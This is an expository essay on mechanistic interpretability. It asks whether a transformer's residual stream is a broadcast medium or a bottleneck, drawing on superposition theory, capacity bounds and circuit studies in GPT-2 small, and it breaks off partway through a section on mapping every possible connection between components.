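# Is the Transformer Residual Stream a Broadcast Medium or a Bottleneck?

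## What is the residual stream, and what would make it a broadcast medium or a bottleneck?

The residual stream is the vector that a transformer keeps for each token of its text and updates at every layer. Transformers are the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and almost every other current language model. Their many computing parts have no direct connections to one another. Each part takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so that later parts can use it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual description of the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

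It is less clear what kind of channel the residual stream is. It might be a broadcast medium, whose contents many parts of the model use at once, or a bottleneck, which limits the information those parts can exchange. The answer matters for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute what they do. Anyone who hopes to understand or supervise a model by inspecting its stream needs to know how much information the stream holds and which of it the rest of the model uses.

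### How a transformer processes text

This section takes its numbers from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers still use because it is small enough to analyze in detail. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks from a vocabulary of 50,257. An embedding table then supplies a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The length of that vector is the model's width, written d, and in large models it can reach the tens of thousands. GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. A ten-token text therefore has ten such vectors, and "the residual stream" loosely refers to all of them.

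The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). Heads and MLPs are the model's components.

An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three short vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average the values, and a last matrix expands the average back to the full width. An MLP works on one position at a time. It maps the vector onto a larger set of neurons, usually four times d, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and maps the result back to width d. The survey *Understanding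 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes heads as mostly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

In these "decoder-only" models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. (The original 2017 transformer also had a separate encoder for the sentence to translate.) After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores give a probability for each possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

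### The additive update

Within a layer, the stream changes by addition alone. If h is the state at one position before the layer, then

h′ = h + (output of head 1) + … + (output of the last head)

h″ = h′ + (output of the MLP)

and h″ is the state that the next layer receives. Each head computes its output from h and from the corresponding states at earlier positions; the MLP computes its output from h′. What a component takes in is a normalised copy, which an extra step has rescaled to a standard size. The stream itself keeps its original scale.

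Barez and colleagues unroll this recursion into a sum, in which the state after any layer equals the embedding plus every component output added so far. After the last layer of GPT-2 small, the sum at each position has 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs (12 layers of 12 heads) and 12 MLP outputs.

Suppose a model is given the text "Spiders have", with each word as one token. At the start, the vector at "have" holds nothing about spiders. If it went straight to the unembedding matrix, the model could only predict what usually follows "have", perhaps "been" or "a". Elhage and colleagues call this route from embedding to read-out the direct path, and their example of what it can learn is that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Now suppose that a head in an early layer, working at "have", puts most of its attention weight on the previous token. It extracts part of the vector at "Spiders"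 and adds it to the vector at "have", which then carries information about both words. An MLP in a middle layer responds to the combination and adds something that raises the score of "eight" at the read-out. If the program picks "eight", that token starts a new vector at the third position, and heads there can draw on both earlier vectors. This example is simplified, because many heads and MLPs would share each of these jobs in a trained model.

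Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and that output stays in the sum until another component cancels it by adding its negative. A component in layer 30 therefore still receives the output of layer 3, but mixed with everything else, and *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that it has no way to read that output separately. This additive update is the standard design, but some recent designs remove the restriction. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes models that replace the fixed sum with a learned weighting over the outputs of earlier layers. The full version requires keeping all of those outputs available.

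In the standard design, the stream is the only channel between layers and between positions, because MLPs treat each position separately and heads read only the stream's states at the current and earlier positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition.

### Features, and the tools for finding them

A component reads the stream by multiplying it with a matrix, which picks out some directions in the d-dimensional space and discards the rest. Components also write along particular directions, and two components communicate when the directions the earlier one writes to overlap with those the later one reads from. Nothing in the architecture ties meaning to individual coordinates, so researchers look for meaning in directions. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior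 unchanged.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the model represents as such a direction: one for "this is about spiders", say, and another for "a number comes next". Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any geometric structure that predicts a concept and has a causal influence on its expression. The narrower usage rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that a state is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

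h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a direction and each α is the strength of that feature for the current input. To measure a strength, one projects h onto the direction. If all the directions stood at right angles, the projection would be exact. Where they do not, other active features leak into the measurement. This leakage is called interference, and it matters because models probably store more features than they have dimensions, a condition known as superposition.

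Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have linear features. They also list counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That assessment seems right, and perhaps a little generous, because many of the methods that support the hypothesis can only return directions. Their success doesn't show how much of the stream has some other form.

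Two of the basic tools, probes and sparse autoencoders, only observe the stream. To build a probe, a researcher collects stream vectors from many texts, labels each text for some property, such as whether it is in the past tense, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from the vector. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that needs no labels. It learns to rebuild each vector from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. Researchers then look at the texts on which a given direction is active and try to name it. They have recovered millions of features this way. Neither tool can establish that the model uses a property, because the property may be present in the stream, and easy for a probe to detect, without any later component responding to it.

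Ablation and swapping test whether the model uses information in the state. In an ablation, the researcher removes a direction from the state partway through a run, or a component's whole output, and compares the result with an untouched run. A swap replaces one concept with another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer". When they exchanged the directions for Soccer and Rugby during the run, it answered "Rugby". The procedure makes the two directions the columns of a matrix V and computes how much of each the state h contains, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It then exchanges the two entries of c to get c′, and the run continues from h + V(c′ − c). The part of h at right angles to both directions doesn't change.

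In another experiment, they asked the model a question about an ant's legs, and swapping in "spider" changed the answer from 6 to 8. A swap is a sharper test than an ablation because researchers can predict the specific new answer it should produce. An ablation can damage performance merely by putting the network into a state that never arose in training.

### What would count as broadcast

A broadcast medium is a channel whose contents are available to many readers at once and are used by many of them. The transformer architecture guarantees the availability. Whatever the first-layer MLP in GPT-2 small writes becomes part of the input to all 143 components in the eleven layers above it, and heads at later positions can read it too. In this weak sense, every transformer broadcasts everything, and no experiment is needed to show it.

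A component can receive a feature without using it, because its weights may not respond to that feature. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compares the stream to a wide radio band on which each component sends and receives on its own frequencies, and asks whether components share common channels or mostly communicate one to one. If only one component read each message, the stream would be a shared medium only in the sense that it carried many separate messages.

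Wang also separates the channels that a model's weights permit from the traffic that flows on actual inputs. Comparing weight matrices shows which components could respond to a feature, without running the model on any text. Finding out which components do respond requires running the model, ablating or swapping the feature, and recording how the output of each later component changes. A change in the model's answer doesn't show which components responded, since a single component that reads the feature on the path to the output could cause it.

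The definition doesn't set a threshold for how many readers count as "many", so relative comparisons are more informative. For example, we can test whether a feature affects more components than a random direction of the same size does, or more than other features do. The result may well differ between features. A stream could carry a few features that many components read and a large number that only a few components read. Gurnee and colleagues argue for something similar with their "J-space", a small set of representations that the model can put into words.

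### Four places where information could be squeezed

A bottleneck is a point that information must pass through and that carries less than the parts on either side could send or use. Whether 768 numbers are a bottleneck therefore depends on how much information the components have to exchange.

The residual stream could be a bottleneck because its vector is narrow compared with the layers that read from and write to it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers before it outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, as do the neurons in the layers after it. They call such vectors "bottleneck activations". These ratios make a bottleneck plausible but don't establish one, because neurons are often inactive and often redundant, so the layers may have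 much less information to pass on than their size suggests. The stream is also exactly as wide as the embedding it starts from, so the input isn't narrowed when it enters. Better evidence would be that components compete for space in the stream, or that the same components perform better when the stream is wider.

Each attention head has its own bottleneck, often 64 or 128 dimensions wide. A head in GPT-2 small compresses the 768 numbers at a position into 64 before moving them, so it can transfer at most a twelfth of the dimensions. This limit applies to each head separately. The twelve heads in a layer have 768 dimensions in total and can carry different parts of the vector.

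Attention between positions imposes a further limit because each head delivers a weighted average. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, that token's value arrives almost intact, but if the weight is spread over a thousand tokens, later components may be unable to recover any single contribution. Attention also never carries information from later layers to earlier ones. A head in layer 20 reads the output of layer 19 at its own position and earlier ones, so it cannot use a result that first appears in layer 30 at any position.

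The sampled token is therefore the only way for late results to re-enter the early layers. It is one of 50,257 possible tokens, so it carries less than 16 bits of information. The final vector used to choose it has 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Some of the rest remains available, because attention heads at later positions can read the intermediate states of earlier ones. But each head reads only from the layer just below its own, so the bottom layers still receive results from the top layers only through the text.

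Only one of these four limits, the width, is a property of the stream itself. The others restrict how components access its contents or how the contents move. A model could have more width than it needs and still lose a lot of information between positions, so "the residual stream is a bottleneck" is a stronger and more specific claim than "transformers contain bottlenecks".

### Global workspace theory

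The best-known proposal for a channel that is both narrow and widely read is global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars put forward in 1988 to explain conscious access, the difference between what a brain merely processes and what a person can report, reason about and act on. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the usual image of a small lit stage in front of an audience of specialised modules, where representations compete for a place and the winners become visible to the whole audience. Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, describe conscious processing in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) as the temporary selection of one piece of information and its broadcast to all receiving processors. In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller,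 Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long characterise the theory by four conditions. The system has specialised *modules* that work in parallel. They connect to a workspace whose limited capacity creates a *bottleneck* and requires selective attention. *Global broadcast* sends the workspace's contents to all modules. The *selection* of what enters depends on the workspace's current state, which lets the workspace direct the modules through a complex task.

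The theory is contested, even as an account of the brain. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested it against a rival theory in 256 participants, using criteria for success and failure that proponents of both had accepted beforehand. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction was fully supported. Some also hold that global workspace theory explains only access, not subjective experience. Despite these disputes, we can still use the four conditions to describe an architecture and ask whether a transformer fits it.

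That architecture has both a bottleneck and broadcast. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) explains that the workspace can process only a limited amount at any time, so contents must be selected before they are broadcast. Evidence that the residual stream is a bottleneck is therefore not evidence against broadcast, or vice versa. The stream could have ample capacity and many readers, in which case its contents would not need to compete for space. It could also carry mostly information that few components read, whether its capacity is ample or scarce. It would resemble a workspace only if its capacity were scarce and many components read its contents, which might be true of a small part of those contents but not of the stream as a whole.

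## How much can one vector hold?

A vector with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 features that do not interfere with one another. If a little interference is tolerable, it can hold far more, and the main limit is then on how many can be active at the same time. "Capacity" can therefore mean several things, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish seven in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The most important distinction for the residual stream is between the feature vocabulary, which is every feature the model can represent on at least one input, and the number of features a single vector can carry at once.

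### Nearly orthogonal directions

Two directions are orthogonal if their dot product is zero. A plane can hold at most two mutually orthogonal directions, ordinary space at most three, and a d-dimensional space at most d. Any further direction must overlap with at least one of the others. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes the same point about neurons, using the pigeonhole principle to show that features cannot each have their own neuron if there are more features than neurons.

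The limit is much looser for directions that are almost orthogonal. The overlap of two directions of length one is their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. For two random directions in d dimensions, the overlap is zero on average and its typical size is 1/√d. At width 4,096 that is 1/64, so the two directions are usually within a degree of a right angle. Large overlaps are extremely rare. The chance that an overlap is bigger than ε, with either sign, is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). Since N directions form about N²/2 pairs, we should expect less than one pair to exceed ε as long as N stays below

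exp(dε²/4).

If overlaps of up to 0.2 are acceptable, this allows about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions at width 4,096. Doubling the width squares the number.

This exponential growth is one of two mathematical results that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give as reasons to expect superposition. It isn't enough by itself, because every reading of a feature suffers interference. Projecting the state h onto the direction φᵢ gives

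φᵢ·h = αᵢ + Σ αⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ),

where αᵢ is the strength of the feature and the sum, over all the other features, is the interference. If a million features were active, a million small errors would add up and swamp the reading.

### Why sparsity makes them usable

An inactive feature has a strength of zero and adds nothing to the sum, so the interference depends on how many features are active. In language, most features are inactive most of the time. Few passages mention spiders, for example. Compressed sensing, the second result that Elhage and colleagues draw on, shows that it is often possible to recover a long list of numbers from a shorter one if almost all the numbers in the long list are zero, although this is impossible in general.

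Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on with probability p. The vector is the first feature minus the second, so a positive value means the first is on and a negative value means the second is on. This code fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero, as if both were off. The total expected squared error is 2p². Reserving the dimension for one feature and always guessing "off" for the other gives an error of p. If each feature is on 1% of the time, sharing the dimension cuts the error fiftyfold.

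The gain depends on a nonlinear read-out, which treats positive and negative values separately. A linear read-out captures at most half of either feature's variance, however rarely the features are active. No read-out can distinguish two inputs that produce the same vector. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can store three features perfectly if only one is active at a time, but when all three are equally strong they sum to zero, the same vector as when none is active.

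### The toy models

Others had proposed superposition before 2022, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration of it in a trained network. They built one small enough to inspect completely. It has to pass a list of feature values x through a smaller number of dimensions and rebuild them on the other side:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a learned offset for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector h represents the residual stream, and the ReLU represents a component that reads from it. In the synthetic data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on important features.

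With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

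The loss explains the difference. For the linear version it is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network the extra interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature gains. A ReLU deletes negative interference, and a negative offset deletes small positive interference too, at the price of weakening the true readings. When features are rarely active together, little interference remains.

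The network switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. In a larger version, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the share of a dimension that each feature received clustered at a few fractions: 1/2 for features in opposite pairs, 2/3 for those in triangles, 3/4 for those in tetrahedra and 2/5 for those in pentagons. These groups lay at right angles to one another, so a feature interfered only with members of its own group.

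Elhage and colleagues suspected that these tidy shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model. Their results for related features seem more likely to hold in language models. The toy model represented features that occurred together in orthogonal directions where there was room, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. We should expect this wherever interference hurts performance, because overlap does no harm between features that are never active at the same time.

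### A worked example at width 4,096

Suppose a model has a residual stream 4,096 dimensions wide and represents a million features, each as a random unit vector. On a given input, k features are active, each with strength 1. A component treats a feature as present if the stream's projection onto that feature's vector exceeds 0.5.

For an absent feature the correct reading is zero, and the actual reading is the sum of k overlaps, each about 1/64 in size. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel and the typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of k:

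noise ≈ √(k/4,096).

The sum closely follows a normal distribution, which gives the number of errors:

| Active features (k) | Noise | False readings in a million | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | fewer than 0.001 | almost none |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 12,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 156,000 | 156 |

With 50 active features, a scan of the whole vocabulary would find all 50 and about three that are not there. With 1,000, the noise is almost as large as the threshold, and 156,000 false readings bury the 844 correct ones. (A component that looks for only a few features faces the same odds on each of them, about one error in six.)

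If the stream is short of anything, it is room for simultaneous features, because the number of active features matters much more than the size of the vocabulary. If the vocabulary grew from a million features to a billion, the model could keep the false readings at three by having 30 features active instead of 50. But with a million features, doubling the number active from 50 to 100 multiplies the false readings by more than 200.

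All this rests on several assumptions that real models break. Active features differ in strength, and a feature of strength 5 adds as much noise variance as 25 features of strength 1. Features active on the same input are related, so their overlaps may not cancel. The stream may also hold things other than sparse features. Nobody knows k for a real model. Gurnee and colleagues count about 25 J-space directions active at once, but those are only part of the stream's contents.

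### Better arrangements and better read-outs

Training could presumably find better directions than random ones, but the possible improvement is limited. Shi and colleagues give N(N − d)/d as the minimum sum of squared overlaps among N unit vectors in d dimensions. For a million features at width 4,096, the average squared overlap is therefore at least 0.996/4,096. Random directions already achieve 1/4,096, so even a perfect arrangement would lower the average by less than half a percent.

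Training can determine which features overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always appeared together. The network learned to represent the features within each set as nearly orthogonal and let the two sets overlap, so features that occurred together interfered very little. On ordinary text, a language model that did the same could carry many more active features than the table suggests, but it would have more interference on unusual combinations.

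Some combinations of features interfere badly even when their directions are random. In the worked example, the seven or eight features closest to an absent feature would push its reading past 0.5 if they were all active at once. Guaranteeing correct readings for every set of k features is therefore much harder than reading typical sets well. According to the bounds that Shi and colleagues collect, the guarantee needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k² if a single linear map does the reading. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that could have produced the vector needs a width proportional only to k·log(N/k), if the directions are suitable.

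A transformer component has neither kind of read-out. The nonlinear function in an MLP can filter out some interference, but it does not perform a search. The width that this kind of read-out requires is still an open problem.

### Storing features and computing with them

A model must also compute new features from the ones it has stored. For example, a component might compute the logical AND of "this is in French" and "this is a recipe" to get "this is a French recipe". Shi and colleagues review two sets of bounds on how many such features a network of limited width can compute, and both show that it can compute fewer features than it can store.

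Adler and Shavit (2024) considered an architecture that can compute any chosen list of M ANDs, depending on its weights. Specifying the list takes about M·log M bits, which the weights must contain. A network with a fixed number of d × d weight matrices, and a fixed number of bits per weight, has only about d² bits. So M can be at most about d²/log d, which is on the order of a million at width 4,096 if we ignore an unknown constant. By contrast, the number of features the vector could store grows exponentially with d. They also constructed a network that comes close to the limit on M for inputs with at most two active features.

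Hänni and colleagues (2024) construct a single layer from which every pairwise AND of N features can be read, with a width that grows only with √N, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the required accuracy. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both "French" and "recipe" then gives a good estimate of whether both are present. The small width doesn't contradict the bound, because this network always computes the same complete list of ANDs, so its weights don't have to specify which ones to compute. Since random connections are enough, a probe that detects an AND in a trained model may have found something that an untrained network would also contain.

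Noise becomes a bigger problem when one computation feeds the next. For deep circuits, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct the errors. A network of width d could then imitate a circuit of width about d^1.5 if few features are active. For d = 4,096, that is roughly 260,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. So far, they have only sketched the proof.

It is less clear that training finds such solutions. Elhage and colleagues did train a small network that computed absolute values with neurons shared among features. In a later experiment, 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 separate functions. Shi and colleagues describe how researchers then traced this result to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training target. Without the mixing, a network trained with the usual squared error computed half the functions and dropped the rest. It spread its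 neurons over all 100 only when the researchers penalised large errors more heavily.

These results suggest that a model's weights limit how many different features it can compute long before the stream runs out of directions for them. Interference in the stream could still limit how many features can be active at once.

### Fifteen hundred tokens in one vector

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov et al., 2025) measured how much text a model can recover from a single vector. The researchers placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, kept the model's weights fixed, and tuned the vector for up to 5,000 steps until the model predicted that text. They recorded the longest text for which the model got at least 99% of the tokens right. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, the maximum was 1,568 tokens for both old novels and fan fiction published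 after the model was trained, and 792 for random words.

Some of those tokens are easy to guess from the text before them. Kuratov and colleagues subtracted the tokens that the model predicted without the vector and found an average gain of 1,094 tokens for the novels and 623 for random words. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and a token from Llama's vocabulary carries at most 17 bits, so the vector could in theory specify a maximum of about 3,860 tokens. The average gains were 28% of that maximum for novels and 16% for random words.

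OPT-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B both have 2,048 dimensions, but OPT-1.3B managed 128 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B managed 512. The amount a vector can usefully hold evidently depends a great deal on the network that reads it, as well as on the vector's width.

A search outside the model found these vectors, and no component wrote them, so they don't show that the residual stream normally carries 1,500 tokens' worth of content. Trained systems that compress text into vectors in a single pass rarely fit more than about ten tokens into each vector without losing information. The vectors found by search also show no sign of an orderly code. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search for the same text, they often got vectors no more alike than vectors for different texts, and points on the line between two solutions produced errors.

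The model also recovers the text one token at a time, and during the test it received the correct earlier tokens at every step. All its layers help to extract the next token, which is far easier than reading 1,568 features from one vector in one layer. The experiment is good evidence that the raw number of bits does not limit the stream, but it gives little evidence about how many features components can exchange while the model processes ordinary text.

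### Width and the loss of language models

As language models grow, their loss, or prediction error, falls along a smooth curve. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference explains part of this curve. They adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, using features that varied in frequency, and adjusted the training to produce more or less superposition. With weak superposition, the network left out the rarer features, and the loss depended on how common those were. With strong superposition, it represented every feature, and the loss was inversely proportional to the width, d, for a wide range of frequency patterns. The geometry explains this result, because the squared overlaps between feature vectors average about 1/d.

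To see if real models behave the same way, Liu and colleagues examined four families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the direction. The squared overlaps between rows did fall roughly as 1/d. They also fitted the loss with

L = C/d^α + L₀,

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on the model's size. The toy model predicts an α of 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. At that value, doubling the width removes about 47% of the first term.

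The match is striking, but other explanations fit it too. The wider models in these families are also deeper and have more parameters, so the match cannot isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues accept that part of the loss must come from the processing in the layers, which their toy model leaves out. They also mention a rival theory that derives the same inverse relation from the averaging of noise across many parameters that do the same job. Shi and colleagues point out that the overlap measurements cover only the unembedding matrix, not the stream in the middle of the network.

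If the interpretation is right, limited width degrades every model somewhat, and the effect shrinks steadily as the width grows, with no threshold at which the stream becomes full. Testing this properly requires widening the stream while keeping the components about the same size.

### What remains unproved

Superposition is very likely in language models, but nobody has confirmed it by counting features directly. Shi and colleagues define "packing degree" as the number of overlapping features that one decoder can read to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 would confirm superposition in a given layer. They found no published measurement of packing degree in a trained language model, mainly because measuring it requires a reliable list of the model's features.

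Sparse autoencoders do not supply a definitive list of a model's features. Researchers choose how many directions an autoencoder's dictionary contains, and in one dictionary of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million were in use. Dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting points also scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some features have a more complicated shape than a single direction, so it is also unclear what to count. GPT-2 small, for example, represents the days of the week as a circle. An autoencoder may cover such a shape with many directions, and counting directions would then overstate the number of features.

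Capacity across layers is another gap. The geometric bounds in this section apply to one vector at one layer, but a component can cancel an earlier output and free its direction for something else. Over a full forward pass, the stream could therefore carry more than it holds at any one moment. Adding up the widths of all the layers would overstate the total, because each state contains most of the one before it. Shi and colleagues found no published bound on this total. Such a bound would have to specify whether a reader can access several layers together or only the latest state, which is all a transformer component can access at its own position.

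No one has yet established a bound on the number of features that affect what the model does, either. Existing results count the features a decoder could recover, including any that no later component responds to.

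## Do components share one channel or use many separate ones?

All components share the residual stream, but two attention heads may exchange no information, because each head reads from and writes to only some of the stream's directions.

### How a head reads and writes

The query, key and value matrices of a head in GPT-2 small each compress the stream's 768 numbers into 64. Each matrix therefore reads from a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, and any part of the stream at right angles to that subspace has no effect on the matrix's output. Whatever the head reads, the vectors it writes also lie in a single 64-dimensional subspace. The full map from what a head reads to what it writes is a 768 × 768 matrix with a rank of at most 64, which means that at most 64 of its directions are independent.

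A single MLP neuron reads from one direction and writes to another. A whole MLP layer is much less selective, because its 3,072 neurons can together respond to all 768 dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues expected that heads could easily write to separate subspaces and avoid interfering with each other. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and its 768-dimensional residual stream has room for only twelve orthogonal 64-dimensional subspaces. The heads could all stay fully separate only if most of them used far fewer than 64 dimensions.

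### Virtual weights

We can find the connection between two components by multiplying the earlier one's output matrix by the later one's input matrix. Elhage and colleagues call the product the components' virtual weights. It describes how strongly the later component responds to the earlier one, as if they were directly connected, however many layers separate them.

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. Component A writes the number 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and component B writes the number 2 along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to it. The state of the stream is the sum, (4.6, 2.8). Three later components each read one direction:

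| Reader | Direction it reads | Virtual weight from A | Virtual weight from B | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| D | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Both coordinates of the state mix the two messages, yet C recovers A's number exactly, and B has no effect on it. A therefore has a separate channel to C, and B has one to D. E receives a mixture of the two messages that it cannot separate. In real models, superposition makes such channels interfere slightly with each other.

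Normalisation is the one exception to this separation. Each component reads a normalised copy of the stream, so a very large output in one direction shrinks the signals that every component reads from other directions.

Between two heads, the virtual weights form a matrix, and there are three such matrices, because the earlier head's output can enter the later head's query, key or value. Through the query or key it changes where the later head attends. Through the value it changes what that head moves. Elhage and colleagues summarise each connection with a composition score,

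C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where W is the writing matrix, R is the reading matrix, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the two matrices share no directions. It reaches 1 only if each uses a single direction and the two directions coincide. In a small model with two layers and no MLPs, the score picked out a link between a head that attends to the previous token and several "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

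### Messages one or two dimensions wide

The composition score was much less useful in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried it on a known circuit in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a sparse subset of a model's connections that is responsible for a given behavior (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). This one completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A duplicate-token head in layer 3 detects that "John" has occurred before. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 receive this signal and pass on which name to avoid. A mover head in layer 9 then puts less attention on that name and copies the other. Earlier experiments had established that these heads work together, but their composition scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

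The scores became informative once Merullo and colleagues split the heads into parts. They used the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a head's matrix as a sum of 64 pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. In one inhibition head, a single piece matched the mover head far better than the other 63, scoring five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads showed a similar pattern, and the duplicate-token head reached the inhibition heads mainly through two pieces. These messages are therefore one or two dimensions wide. The link between previous-token and induction heads had no standout piece and may need a wider channel.

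To test whether the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues deleted single pieces from the weights. They measured how much more attention the mover head paid to "Mary" than to the first "John", on a scale from −1 to 1. Deleting the best-matching piece from an inhibition head usually lowered this score by 7–14%, although for one of the four heads it made little difference. The score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept only the best-matching pieces and deleted everything else the inhibition heads wrote, and to 0.04 when they kept only each head's strongest piece instead. The direction a head writes to most strongly is therefore not necessarily the one that a particular later head reads.

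They also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a vector along the channel. Pushing the vector in one direction made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and pushing it in the other made the head avoid the second, regardless of what the names were. This means the channel carries a name's position, not the name itself. Random heads and other pieces did not have this effect. Swapping the channel's contents between closely matched sentences removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name in its output scores, but reversed the preference in only 35% of cases. The channel is therefore a main route for this information, but probably not the only one.

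### When a narrow channel gets crowded

The inhibition heads are also active in ordinary text, especially in lists, so Merullo and colleagues gave the model a "laundry list" task. The text names 3 to 20 objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. The model's accuracy falls as the list gets longer.

With more than two objects, changing one piece made the mover head attend mostly to the first or last object and skip the ones between. The researchers then varied three pieces together, which gave them a three-dimensional space divided by position in the list, with one region for the first object, one for the last, and a wedge for each object in between. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became very small and started to break up.

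Setting the three pieces to the region for the correct object raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unaltered model's accuracy on lists of four.

Merullo and colleagues connect the failures on long lists to this crowding, but crowding can't explain every failure. The unaltered model fails on more than a third of the three-object lists, which fit easily in the space, and the intervention repairs many of those failures. GPT-2 small evidently has trouble setting the channel to the right value as well as fitting enough values into it. Neither problem shows that the stream is full, since the channel takes up three of its 768 dimensions. Larger models lose accuracy more slowly as lists grow, and Pythia-6.9B does well on lists of up to about ten objects. Nobody has established whether the larger models use the same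 mechanism.

### A map of every possible connection

Merullo and colleagues started from a circuit that others had traced. Wang instead computed the composition score for every pair of components that could communicate, including individual neurons and the embedding and unembedding matrices. GPT-2 small has about 630 million such pairs, and Pythia-6.9B, the largest of the seven models Wang mapped, has about 130 billion. The other five are GPT-2 medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M and two smaller Pythia models.

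The squared score has a convenient interpretation:

C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ.

Here qₗ is the share of the writer's strength in its direction l, pₖ is the share of the reader's sensitivity in its direction k, and θₖₗ is the angle between the two directions. If we rotated the writer's directions at random, C² would average exactly 1/d, so the chance level is the same for every pair.

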